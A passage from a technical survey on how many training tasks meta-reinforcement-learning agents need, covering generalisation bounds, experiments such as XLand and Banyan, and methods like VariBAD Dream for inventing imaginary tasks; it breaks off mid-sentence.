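The problem is $D$, which bounds how much more likely a history can be in one task than in another under the same policy. If a single step can be up to $q$ times as likely in one task as in another, $D$ can reach $q^T$. With $q = 2$ and $T = 20$, the factor $D^2$ is $2^{40}$, about a trillion. On the half-circle, $q$ is infinite, because a reward at 70 degrees is certain in some tasks and impossible in others. Adding a little noise to every transition makes $q$ finite but still large.

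The bound improves if tasks differ only in a few places. Suppose the 20 steps form two episodes, and the agent passes through a state that distinguishes tasks at most once in each. Then $D$ is about $q^2$ and $D^2$ is 16. Another version of the bound, for a finite set of tasks, has no exponential dependence on $T$, but it has the probability of the rarest task in a denominator, so one very rare task can make the bound too large to be useful.

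### Estimating the task distribution

Rimon and colleagues regularise the task distribution instead of the policy. They describe each task by a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, such as the goal's angle, and assume that tasks are drawn from a density $f(\theta)$. They estimate $f$ from $n$ sampled tasks and use the policy that is Bayes-optimal for the estimate $\hat f$. Their guarantee for this policy takes only a few steps to derive.

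Let $L_f(\pi)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ when tasks come from $f$. On any single task the cost of a trial is at most $C_{\max}T$, so replacing $f$ by $\hat f$ can change the expected cost by no more than

$$|L_f(\pi) - L_{\hat f}(\pi)| \le C_{\max}T \int |f(\theta) - \hat f(\theta)|\, d\theta = C_{\max}T\,\|f-\hat f\|_1 .$$

Call the right-hand side $A$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the estimate and $\pi^*$ the best for the true distribution. Then

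$$L_f(\hat\pi) \le L_{\hat f}(\hat\pi) + A \le L_{\hat f}(\pi^*) + A \le L_f(\pi^*) + 2A .$$

The first and last steps apply the first inequality, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$ under $\hat f$. The regret is therefore at most $2C_{\max}T\,\|f-\hat f\|_1$.

It remains to bound the error of the estimate. Rimon and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump of width $h$ on each sampled task and averages the bumps. Wide bumps blur the density, and narrow ones leave too few samples under each. Up to constants, the largest error at any point is

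$$h^\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n h^d}} ,$$

where $\alpha$, at most 1, measures how smooth $f$ is. The two terms balance at $h = (\log n/n)^{1/(2\alpha+d)}$. Multiplying the largest error by the volume $|\Theta|$ of the parameter space gives a bound on the total error, and hence, with probability at least $1 - 1/n$,

$$\text{regret} \le 2C_{\max}T\,|\Theta|\,C_d \Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}},$$

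with $C_d$ a constant that depends on the dimension, the smoothness and the size of the space.

The result requires the training tasks to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the test tasks. The parameter space must have finite volume, and the density must be bounded and change gradually: $|f(\theta)-f(\theta')| \le C_\alpha\|\theta-\theta'\|^\alpha$. A uniform distribution over the half-circle violates the last condition because its density drops abruptly to zero at the ends of the arc. However, this only causes problems near the ends, and the affected region shrinks as the bumps get narrower.

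The horizon $T$ now enters only as a factor, but the dimension $d$ has moved into the exponent. With $\alpha = 1$ and the logarithm ignored, the bound falls as $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, so halving it takes $2^{2+d}$ times as many tasks:

| Dimension of the task parameters | Tasks needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times as many |
| 2 | 16 times as many |
| 5 | 128 times as many |
| 10 | 4,096 times as many |

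A training set of 100 tasks would have to grow to 800 if the tasks vary along one dimension and to 409,600 if they vary along ten. A rough count shows why more dimensions require more tasks. Suppose the agent can handle a new goal only if some training goal lies within 0.2 of it. Each training goal then covers about an eighth of the arc, and about 22 random goals leave 5% of the arc uncovered. If tasks had a second parameter that also had to match to within an eighth of its range, the agent would need about 180 tasks. A third such parameter would raise that to about 1,450.

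Which guarantee is better depends on the problem. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the bound of Tamar and colleagues falls as $n^{-1/4}$ regardless of the dimension $d$, so halving it takes 16 times as many tasks. Rimon and colleagues consider this bound preferable when trials are short and $q$ is finite, and their own preferable when trials are long and $d$ is small. If the parameters are all the transition and cost probabilities, $d$ is very large. For example, 10 states, 5 actions and 2 cost levels give 600 parameters.

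### When tasks vary in only a few ways

Many of those 600 numbers may vary together. If the tasks are robots that differ only in mass, one number determines all the transition probabilities. Rimon and colleagues prove a second bound for such cases. Their procedure uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the $d'$ directions in which the sampled tasks vary most, estimates the density only in those directions, and maps the result back to the full space. The density term then falls as $(\log n/n)^{\alpha'/(2\alpha'+d')}$, where $\alpha'$ is the smoothness of the density in the smaller space. With 100 parameters but $d' = 2$ and $\alpha' = 1$, halving this term takes 16 times as many tasks instead of $2^{102}$ times.

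The bound also gains a second term,

$$2C_{\max}T^2C_g\sqrt{E_n + \epsilon(d-d')} ,$$

where $C_g$ limits how fast a task's behaviour changes with its parameters, $E_n$ is the error from finding the directions with only $n$ tasks, and $\epsilon$ is the largest variance in any direction left out. $E_n$ vanishes as $n$ grows, but the part with $\epsilon$ does not. Suppose $C_g = 1$, $T = 20$, and each of the 98 discarded directions has a variance of just 0.0001. This term alone is then about four times $C_{\max}T$, the largest regret possible. So "nearly on a subspace" has to mean very nearly before the formula guarantees anything.

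PCA also finds only flat subspaces. The half-circle goals lie on a curve when described by their two coordinates, so PCA needs both dimensions even though one angle is enough to specify each goal. Rimon and colleagues note that a non-linear method may work better in practice, but their proof does not cover non-linear methods.

*MAMBA* extends the analysis to tasks that consist of $K$ independent sub-tasks, each with $D$ parameters. Estimating each sub-task's distribution separately gives a bound that is $K$ times the bound for dimension $D$. Ten rooms, each with its own one-parameter hidden goal, have ten parameters in total, but halving the bound takes 8 times as many tasks, the same as for a single room. One goal in a ten-dimensional space also has ten parameters, but the agent has to get all ten right at once. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks an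 agent needs.

### How far to trust the numbers

Both guarantees are upper bounds for particular methods, and they are very loose. For one parameter with a range of $\pi$ and $\alpha = 1$, the formula for $C_d$ gives a value above 29. The bound of Rimon and colleagues drops below $C_{\max}T$ only after more than 100 million training goals. In their experiments, however, VariBAD performed nearly optimally on new half-circle goals after training on 40. The formulas are useful for showing how the required number of training tasks grows, but not for deciding how many to build.

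These analyses also assume easier conditions than most agents face. Rimon and colleagues treat each training task's parameters as known, while a meta-RL agent usually has to infer them from transitions alone. Their policy $\hat\pi$ is exactly Bayes-optimal for the estimated distribution, but such a policy is rarely feasible to compute. Tamar and colleagues likewise analyse optimal solutions of their regularised problem, and they require finite sets of states, actions and costs. Real training could do worse than these optimal solutions, though Tamar and colleagues suggest it could also do better because imperfect optimisation can itself act as regularisation.

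Finally, both results concern new draws from the training distribution, so they give no assurance about goals on the lower half of the circle.

### Lower bounds and newer theory

An upper bound doesn't rule out that a better method could need fewer tasks. Lower bounds on the number of tasks are rarer, and the example with $2^T$ tasks applies only to training without regularisation. Most other negative results measure something other than the number of tasks.

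One of them shows that errors in the learned distribution can be expensive. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied Thompson sampling on bandits with a wrong prior. Over $H$ pulls, the wrong prior costs at most

$$2H^2 B \cdot \mathrm{TV},$$

where $B$ is the range of the arms' mean rewards and TV, the total variation distance, is half of $\|f-\hat f\|_1$. In the worst case the loss really is of this order. With TV = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1 and 20 pulls, the limit is 8. The inequality of Rimon and colleagues gives 0.8 for the same error. The two figures have different baselines, since Simchowitz and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with itself under the correct prior, not with the Bayes-optimal policy. Still, an agent that explores by sampling may need a more accurate prior, and hence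 more training tasks, than one that plans for its uncertainty.

An agent can recover from a poor prior if it has enough time on a task and the prior does not rule that task out. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* that, for some sets of tasks, even exact knowledge of the task distribution reduces total regret by at most a constant factor once there are enough test episodes. The case for meta-training therefore rests mainly on short trials, where mistakes in the prior also hurt most.

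Ye and colleagues also give a more encouraging result. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable average performance, their algorithm needs a number of tasks proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ times the logarithm of a measure of how many different policies there are. Halving the error therefore takes only four times as many tasks. But these policies have no memory and cannot adapt. On the half-circle, the best of them would do something like always walk to the same point.

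More kinds of task can also slow adaptation itself. In *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Mutti and Tamar (2024) assume perfect meta-training, after which the agent knows each of $M$ possible tasks exactly and only has to identify the one it faces. Even if every two tasks differ clearly somewhere, the regret can grow in proportion to $M$ in the worst case. The best general method they discuss has an upper bound on regret that grows with $M^2$. If the tasks fall into $K$ clusters of up to $N$ tasks each, and the agent can identify the cluster first, $K^2 + N^2$ replaces $M^2$ in the bound. For 100 users of a film service in 10 groups of 10, this reduces the term from 10,000 to 200.

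Learning can be hard even when tasks are similar. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that training an agent to generalise can take an infeasible number of queries even when the environments have very similar rewards and dynamics and share an optimal policy. This worst-case result is about how much the agent must interact with the environments, not how many tasks it needs.

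A newer analysis separates the sources of error. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the gap between average return in training and expected return at test time by

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;\mathcal{M}_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n I(\phi_i;\mathcal{M}_i\mid\theta)}\right).$$

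Here $P$ and $Q$ are the training and test distributions, $\theta$ is the meta-trained parameters, and $\phi_i$ is the policy adapted to task $i$. The first term measures the mismatch between the distributions, which training on more tasks from $P$ does not reduce. The second measures how strongly the meta-trained parameters depend on the particular $n$ tasks, and Liu expects it to fall as $n$ grows. The third measures how much information the adapted policy contains about its task, averaged over tasks, and it does not vanish.

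That third term makes the bound hard to use, because an adapted policy has to reflect its task. If the policy reveals which eighth of the half-circle contains the goal, the information is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, and the third term is about $2.04/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is already uninformative, and its decomposition into terms is more useful than the total.

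Liu also considers an agent that is trained on a broad set of tasks but used on only a narrow part of it. If $n$ grows while the number of relevant tasks stays fixed, the bound may not improve and can get looser. A looser bound doesn't necessarily mean worse performance, but the result is a reason to count relevant tasks separately from the total.

### Diversity as the range of directions covered

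Some of the newest theory concerns the variety of tasks rather than their number. Most of it covers in-context learning in general, usually in models trained by supervised learning. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) describes the theory for agents trained by reinforcement learning as much less developed.

A common test problem is linear regression, where each task is a vector of coefficients $w$ and the model sees example pairs with $y = w^\top x$ plus noise before predicting $y$ for a new $x$. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on coefficient vectors from a limited part of the space and then enlarged that part. At first the models worked only on the kinds of task they had trained on, but with enough diversity they switched to a solution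 that worked across the whole task space.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation. It analyses a single layer of simplified attention, trained on groups of tasks whose coefficient vectors each lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Suppose there are four inputs, and one group of tasks depends only on inputs 1 and 2 while the other depends only on inputs 2 and 3. The trained model can also handle a task that combines inputs 1 and 3, although such tasks have zero probability under the training distribution. It fails on a task that depends on input 4. In general, the model succeeds on any task in the span of the training subspaces. Outside the span, its error depends on the angle between the new task and those subspaces.

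Diversity also speeds up training in this model. In-context learners often make no visible progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Kwon and colleagues show that the model spends the slow phase learning the directions that the groups share, and then learns the others quickly. Training on separate groups that share some directions shortens the slow phase, compared with drawing tasks from the whole span at once. The researchers observed similar effects in a GPT-2 model and with non-linear functions.

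Kwon and colleagues' result looks far more favourable than Rimon and colleagues', which needs 4,096 times as many tasks to halve a bound, but the two start from different assumptions. Rimon and colleagues assume only that the task density is smooth, so their estimate needs samples throughout the task space. Kwon and colleagues study linear regression, where a solution that works along each direction also works for combinations of those directions. They also train on the expected loss, as if tasks were unlimited, so their theorem concerns which directions the tasks cover and doesn't give a number of tasks. Finally, their model is given its examples, while a meta-RL agent has to explore to get them.

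Greater variety can hurt performance when data are limited. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that heavier-tailed training distributions, in which extreme cases are more common, help a model select the right task at test time, especially after a distribution shift. But these distributions make the model generalise worse when training data are limited.

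## What do experiments show when the number of training tasks is varied?

Where the theoretical bounds are too loose to determine how many training tasks an agent needs, researchers can measure the number directly by training the same kind of agent on more and more tasks and testing it on tasks it hasn't seen. Keeping everything else the same is difficult because, with a fixed number of training steps, more tasks mean less practice on each, and a larger collection of tasks usually differs from a smaller one in several ways at once.

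### From memorising tasks to learning new ones

Supervised learning allows the cleanest test because researchers can generate tasks easily. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) creates tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task has its own random matrix, which mixes the pixels of every image, and its own shuffled assignment of labels to digits. A transformer sees a sequence of labelled images from one task and predicts the label of the next image. Its weights stay fixed at test time, so it can improve during the sequence only by using the context.

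With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them. It classified images from those tasks correctly straight away, gained nothing from further examples, and failed on new tasks. With more training tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task they came from, so its accuracy rose during the sequence, but only on the training tasks. With still more, its accuracy also rose on new tasks, including ones made from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. After training on digits alone and then seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, it classified the next one correctly 62% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

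The change from memorising to general learning was abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer with 32 random seeds at each of several task counts, and almost every run clearly did one or the other. Some runs began to generalise at about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did at larger counts. In a broader set of experiments that also varied model size, generalisation required at least 8,192 tasks. The outcome near the threshold depends on the random seed, so an experiment with one run per task count could easily misplace it.

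The figure of 6,000 doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where an agent has to explore to get its examples. But the memorising phase closely resembles meta-overfitting in reinforcement learning, as when the robot chef recognises its training kitchens.

### Different kinds of variety

Tasks in reinforcement learning can differ in their dynamics, their rewards or both, so a single count of tasks doesn't show how many different dynamics and rewards there are. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, varied these two numbers separately in a problem called ColorGrid. The agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid in which every cell gives a different hidden reward, and it should find the best cell and stay there. A hidden permutation scrambles the labels of the cells, so the agent doesn't see its true position. When it moves to the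 next cell, its observed position jumps to an unrelated part of the grid.

The permutation defines the environment, and the cell values define the reward function. There are $81!$ possible environments, or more than $10^{120}$, and infinitely many reward functions. Grigsby and colleagues trained an off-policy version of RL² on large datasets of random behaviour, using different combinations of the number of environments and the number of reward functions. The agent had six episodes to adapt to each test task.

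Adding either environments or reward functions improved performance on held-out tasks, but the gap between training and held-out tasks closed only with a diverse mixture of both.

The total number of tasks can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Ten thousand ColorGrid tasks could consist of 10,000 reward functions in one environment. The agent could then store that environment's map in its weights, and the map would be wrong everywhere else. The tasks could also consist of one reward function in 10,000 environments. The best cell would then always be in the same true position, so the agent could learn to walk there without learning to search. Combining 100 environments with 100 reward functions also gives 10,000 tasks, but neither shortcut works across all of them.

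These results come from at least three runs per setting on one artificial problem. The fixed datasets probably also lowered the scores, because on a 5 × 5 grid the same kind of agent did much better when it collected its own data. Grigsby and colleagues used the comparison to motivate MetaBFM, a method designed to adapt to new rewards after training on fewer reward functions.

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of task variety in a grid world called Banyan. The agent has to produce a goal object by transforming other objects or combining them in the right order. It sees the grid and the goal object but not the recipe for making it. Tasks can differ in the layout of the walls, the objects involved, and the structure, which is the pattern of steps that leads to the goal.

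Seth and colleagues trained agents for 100 million steps on one task distribution, then switched them to another and measured how much their success dropped at the switch. They varied the first distribution from 1 to 10,000 layouts, 1 to 10,000 sets of objects, or 1 to 256 structures, changing only one of these numbers at a time. The second always contained 10,000 new layouts or object sets, or 256 new structures. Increasing any of the three numbers shrank the drop towards zero, with two different learning algorithms. In a related problem with continuous movement, the drop shrank from about 95 percentage points with one set of objects to about 50 with 1,000.

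Agents also did better on the first distribution after training on the second when the first contained more structures. Extra layouts and objects made no visible difference. Seth and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse a known order of steps when only the walls or objects change, but needs a new order for each new structure. If so, a few new structures may teach an agent more than a thousand new layouts.

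Unlike a context-based agent, these agents kept updating their weights after the switch. But their success right at the switch depends almost entirely on what they learned before it, so this part of the experiment is close to a test with fixed weights. It supports the idea that variety helps a policy cope with unfamiliar tasks, but it provides little evidence about adaptation over several episodes, because the agents' memory was reset after each one.

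### A pool of 25 billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known large experiment, in which a DeepMind team trained an agent called AdA. AdA sees a simulated 3D world, XLand 2.0, through a first-person camera. Each task combines a world of terrain and objects with a game. The game sets a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules for making new objects. For example, a sphere and a pyramid that come close together might be replaced by a black cube.

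The agent knows the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. Other rules lead to dead ends by using up objects that the goal requires. The agent therefore has to experiment, remember what happened and do better after the next reset. During training, a trial had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each. (The paper uses the words "trial" and "episode" the other way round.)

The single-player version of AdA had 353 million weights, about half of them in a transformer whose memory covered the previous 1,800 steps. It trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. This took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, including one week to train a smaller teacher, and AdA was still improving at the end. Each episode has at least 75 steps, so AdA trained for at most 1.3 billion episodes and could have practised at most about a twentieth of the tasks in its pool.

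Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same distribution, with worlds and games not used in training. They scored it by dividing its reward in the last episode by that of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. AdA's score rose with more episodes on over 80% of the tasks. It kept improving up to 13 episodes, more than twice the number it had trained on. With only one episode, it did as well as an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempt worse.

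The team also wrote 30 tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people, who had first practised on 23 other tasks. Both AdA and the people improved with more episodes, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. The scores themselves are harder to compare because the human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. In one of these tasks, the player has to use an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Even 25 billion tasks can leave out a skill if the process that generates them rarely produces tasks that require it, and a larger pool from the same process would have about the same proportion of such tasks.

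To measure the effect of the pool itself, Bauer and colleagues compared two sizes:

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents trained on the large pool scored higher on the test tasks than agents of the same size trained on the small one. The difference was clearest at the 20th percentile, the score that an agent exceeds on 80% of tasks, so the larger pool helped most on the tasks where agents did worst. The larger of two transformers also gained more from the larger pool. Bauer and colleagues suggest this is because large models overfit more easily to a small pool.

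The small pool contains 200 million tasks but only 4,000 worlds, so the agent may well be overfitting to worlds or games rather than to whole tasks. In ten million trials with tasks drawn at random, an agent would rarely meet the same task twice, but it would meet each world an average of 2,500 times with the small pool and 200 times with the large one.

The comparison can't separate the effect of more worlds from the effect of more games, because both increased together, worlds by a factor of 12.5 and games by a factor of 10. ColorGrid suggests that both could matter. The shape of the curve between the two pool sizes is also unknown. Bauer and colleagues ran only one random seed per setting, which they justify by the low variation they saw between seeds. All these agents also began by imitating the same teacher, which had trained on the small pool, and this may have narrowed the difference.

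A separate test kept the pool the same size but varied the complexity of its tasks. Flat terrain, for example, usually makes a task easier than varied terrain. Bauer and colleagues found that low task complexity can limit how much a larger model helps.

### Choosing tasks from the pool

Most randomly generated XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. AdA's training therefore used a curriculum, a procedure that selects tasks according to the agent's current ability. Bauer and colleagues compared two curricula against uniform random sampling.

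In the simpler curriculum, no-op filtering, the agent and a policy that does nothing each play every new task ten times. The task enters training only if doing nothing doesn't work, the agent doesn't already do well, and the scores vary enough to suggest there is something to learn. The other curriculum, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent seems to have the most room for improvement. It estimates this from the errors in the agent's value predictions during the last episode, because errors in earlier episodes are less informative while the agent is still exploring. A new task enters the archive if its estimate is higher than the archive's lowest, and the agent trains only on tasks from the archive.

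Both curricula did much better than uniform sampling, whether the agent had one episode to adapt or many. They also reached the same scores in fewer training steps. Prioritised level replay did slightly better than the other curriculum, especially when the agent had many episodes to adapt. Under both curricula, the agent began with simple tasks and moved on to more complex ones, although neither procedure measures complexity. The size of a pool is thus a poor measure of how much useful practice it provides, since the agent may have little to learn from most of the tasks at any given moment.

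### When more variety slows learning

Training on more tasks can also delay learning. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a transformer on 65,536 tasks, its error barely changed for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. More tasks made this plateau longer. In runs limited to 50,000 steps, the transformer therefore generalised only with an intermediate number of tasks. It memorised the tasks if there were too few, and was still on the plateau when training ended if there were too many.

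Larger batches shortened the plateau, but the model had to see more tasks in total to get past it. Making some tasks easier also helped. Kirsch and colleagues used the same label assignment for part of every batch, so that the model could make early progress by memorising it. The plateau disappeared, and the model still learned the general method. This worked even when the fixed assignment made up a large share of the training data.

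Banyan provides a comparable result for reinforcement learning. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten task distributions in a row, with 100 million steps on each. Every distribution had $n$ layouts and $n$ of the longest recipes, and therefore $n^2$ combinations of the two, along with shorter tasks taken from the same recipes. Beyond $n = 16$, more variety lowered the agent's success at the end of the tenth distribution:

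| Layouts and recipes, $n$ | Combinations, $n^2$ | Training steps per combination | Success on the tenth distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 390,625 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 97,656 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 24,414 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 16,384 | 6,104 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 1,526 | 0.81 |

The third column is 100 million steps divided by the number of combinations. It overstates how much the agent practiced each one, since the agent also spent time on the shorter tasks. At $n = 256$, the steps were enough for about six full-length episodes per combination.

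With $n = 16$, success rose from about 0.69 at the end of the first distribution to 0.94 at the end of the tenth. With $n = 256$, it rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 after the third distribution. However, the same agents' success on the first distribution kept rising, from 0.77 to 0.93, although they never trained on it again. Seth and colleagues conclude that training kept improving the agents at what the distributions had in common, to the detriment of what was specific to the newest one.

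Lack of practice could also explain the decline, since $n$ and the number of steps per combination change together. It doesn't easily explain why the agents did better on the oldest distribution than on the one they had just practised. But the experiment doesn't show whether more steps on each distribution would remove the decline.

Larger networks did not remove it, and neither did a transformer or any of three methods designed for continual learning. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles. Most of these experiments used three seeds.

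An agent that adapts by context doesn't update its weights on a new task, so the plateau over ten distributions doesn't describe its adaptation. A similar plateau could still occur in meta-training if the training tasks change over time. For example, a developer might add a new batch of kitchens to the robot chef's training every month, or use a curriculum that gradually replaces old tasks with new ones. Banyan gives some reason to expect that the chef would start well in each new batch but might then be slow to learn what is specific to that batch.

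### Model size

An agent also needs a network that can make use of many tasks. Kirsch and colleagues varied both model size and the number of tasks, and found that the transformer generalised only when both were large. They compared it with a plain classifier that sees one image at a time and so has no context. The number of tasks the classifier could fit grew in proportion to its size, but it never generalised to new ones.

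Memory size affected performance more than the number of weights did. Kirsch and colleagues found that architectures with equally large memories performed about equally well, even when their numbers of weights were very different. A transformer has an unusually large memory because it stores keys and values for every step in every layer. Similarly, Bauer and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network failed to adapt in XLand, but adding attention over its past activations recovered most of the transformer's performance.

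Large models can be hard to train, no matter how many tasks are available. In a two-player version of XLand, a transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. The larger model did better when the models spent their first four billion steps also learning to match the action probabilities of a trained 23-million-weight teacher, a technique called distillation. Distillation helped even when the student was no larger than its teacher. The student still reached higher scores for the same total experience, counting the teacher's training.

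McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, studied how model size relates to the number of tasks by training agents on sets of 10, 25 and 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Simple networks matched or beat several specialised architectures with the same number of weights. Most of the benefit of larger networks came from enlarging the critic. Shrinking the actor to a fifth of its width hardly affected performance, but shrinking the critic reduced it severely.

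When trained on 10 tasks, larger networks had more dormant neurons (units that contribute almost nothing to the output) than smaller ones. With 50 tasks, even large networks had almost none. McLean and colleagues treat dormant neurons as a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn, and conclude that model size and the number of tasks should increase together.

This evidence is indirect. The large networks with many dormant neurons still had higher success rates than smaller ones. Agents trained for two million steps per task, so the 50-task agents also trained five times as long as the 10-task agents. All the agents were given the identity of their current task and were scored on their training tasks, so the experiment doesn't test adaptation.

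McLean and colleagues found that training on more tasks kept a network able to learn. Seth and colleagues found that too much variety hindered learning, but the results are compatible because McLean's agents trained on all their tasks at once and Seth's encountered new ones in sequence. Continual backpropagation, which replaces the least useful units in a network, was one of the methods that failed in Banyan. Its failure suggests that dormant neurons were not the main cause of the plateau there.

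### Why no single number is enough

On the half-circle, 40 training goals were enough for nearly optimal behaviour on new goals. Kirsch's small transformer needed about 6,000 tasks, and in XLand 200 million tasks still left room for improvement. The problems differ in too many ways for these figures to form a single trend.

The dimension of the task space explains part of the difference, as the theoretical bounds suggest, but it can also mislead. The number of different things the agent has to learn to do is what matters, and it can be far smaller than the number of task parameters. An MNIST task, for example, involves a random matrix, which has more than 600,000 entries for images of 28 × 28 pixels. Estimating the distribution of all those entries would take an enormous number of tasks, but the agent doesn't need to do so because one procedure, such as comparing a new image with the labelled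 ones, works for almost any matrix.

Capacity matters because a network can reduce its training error either by memorising tasks or by learning a general method. A network that is too small may be unable to do either. A larger one can learn the general method but can also memorise more tasks, which may be why AdA's larger model gained more from the larger pool. The training budget also matters, since a number of tasks that works well in a long run can leave a short run stuck on a plateau.

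A developer who needs a number for a particular agent will therefore have to measure it. ColorGrid suggests doing so separately for each way the tasks vary. The robot chef, for example, would be tested on familiar recipes in new kitchens, new recipes in familiar kitchens, and new recipes in new kitchens. If it does well on the first test and badly on the second, adding more kitchens to its training is unlikely to help much.

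## Can an agent learn to adapt from fewer hand-made tasks?

If tests show that a robot chef needs to train in more kitchens, somebody has to build them and decide what to reward in each. Developers can avoid some of this work by inventing tasks that resemble existing ones, choosing or generating tasks with less effort, or training the agent without rewards. Each method depends on an assumption about how new tasks relate to old ones.

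### Inventing tasks between the known ones

The density-estimation bounds assume that the learner knows each training task's parameters, which a meta-RL agent normally doesn't. In their practical method, VariBAD Dream, Rimon and colleagues therefore use a substitute: the output of VariBAD's encoder at the end of an episode, when the agent has found out most of what it can about the task. Meta-training works as follows:

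1. For the first 5,000 iterations, the agent trains only on real tasks, because early latent vectors carry little information.
2. The algorithm then collects the final latent vector from each real task and places a Gaussian bump on it, which gives a smoothed density over tasks.
3. It draws new latent vectors from this density. Each one defines a "dream" task.
4. The agent acts in the ordinary simulator, but VariBAD's decoder supplies the rewards, which it predicts from the dream task's latent vector.
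5. The policy trains on real and dream tasks together.

If the training goals include 60 and 70 degrees, a latent vector near theirs might decode to a goal at 64 degrees. Because only the rewards are imaginary, dream tasks reduce design work but not the number of environment steps, and this version can't generate new dynamics.

Rimon and colleagues trained agents on 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals on a half-circle, with 15 random seeds, and tested them on 50 new goals. Dream tasks modestly raised the average return with 20 and 30 training goals. With 40, ordinary VariBAD was already close to optimal, so there was little room for improvement. With 10, both methods failed. A rough calculation fits this pattern. If each training goal covers about an eighth of the arc, 10 random goals leave about 26% of it uncovered, 20 leave 7% and 40 leave less than 1%. Smoothing can fill narrow gaps, but with 10 goals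 the gaps are probably too wide. On this problem, the method replaces at most about 20 training goals.

An older approach mixes latent vectors instead of smoothing them. Lee and Chung (2021), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture*, compute a weighted sum of the latent vectors $m^{(i)}$ of $n$ training tasks:

$$\hat m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, m^{(i)}, \qquad w \sim \eta\cdot\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1) - \frac{\eta-1}{n}.$$

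The Dirichlet distribution produces random positive weights that sum to 1. With $\eta = 1$, the mixture is an average of known tasks. With $\eta = 2$ and two tasks, each weight can range from −0.5 to 1.5, so the mixture can also lie beyond either task. Mixing a task of running east with one of running north should give a task of running north-east. In most of the experiments, $\eta = 1$ worked best.

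This fails if the decoder ignores the latent vector. On a grid with 18 training goals, the decoder learned that the other cells never contain a reward, so it always predicted zero there. Lee and Chung therefore randomly hid the state and action from the decoder during training, so that it had to rely on the latent vector. The resulting agent earned higher returns than standard meta-RL methods on 27 grid goals not used in training, and on locomotion tasks with separate training and test ranges.

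On the half-circle, however, mixing did worse than smoothing. If the latent vector held just the goal's two coordinates, the average of goals at 0 and 180 degrees would be the centre of the circle, where the robot starts. Random averages of a dozen goals would cluster around a point 0.64 above the centre, 0.36 short of the arc. The agent would practise looking for goals where there are none, and most of its imaginary tasks would be nearly the same. A real latent vector needn't hold coordinates, but when Rimon and colleagues plotted the decoded rewards, smoothing had produced more realistic and more varied tasks than mixing. They point out that the goals in Lee and Chung's tests filled a rectangular area, where the average of two goals is usually another possible goal.

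Mixing therefore assumes that tasks halfway between known ones are realistic. This can be false. For example, no real kitchen is the average of one with a gas hob and one with an electric hob. Smoothing stays closer to the known tasks, so it is less likely to produce unrealistic ones, but it needs more known tasks to start with.

### Choosing which tasks to train on

A developer who can train on only a few tasks can still choose them carefully. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies problems where a single known number distinguishes the tasks, such as the length of a pole that the agent has to balance. Its method, MBTL, trains a separate policy on each chosen task and reuses it unchanged on other tasks.

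MBTL assumes that a policy's score falls in proportion to the distance between its training task $x$ and the new task $x'$. It estimates the score on $x$ itself with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for tasks nobody has trained on yet. The next training task is the one with the highest value of

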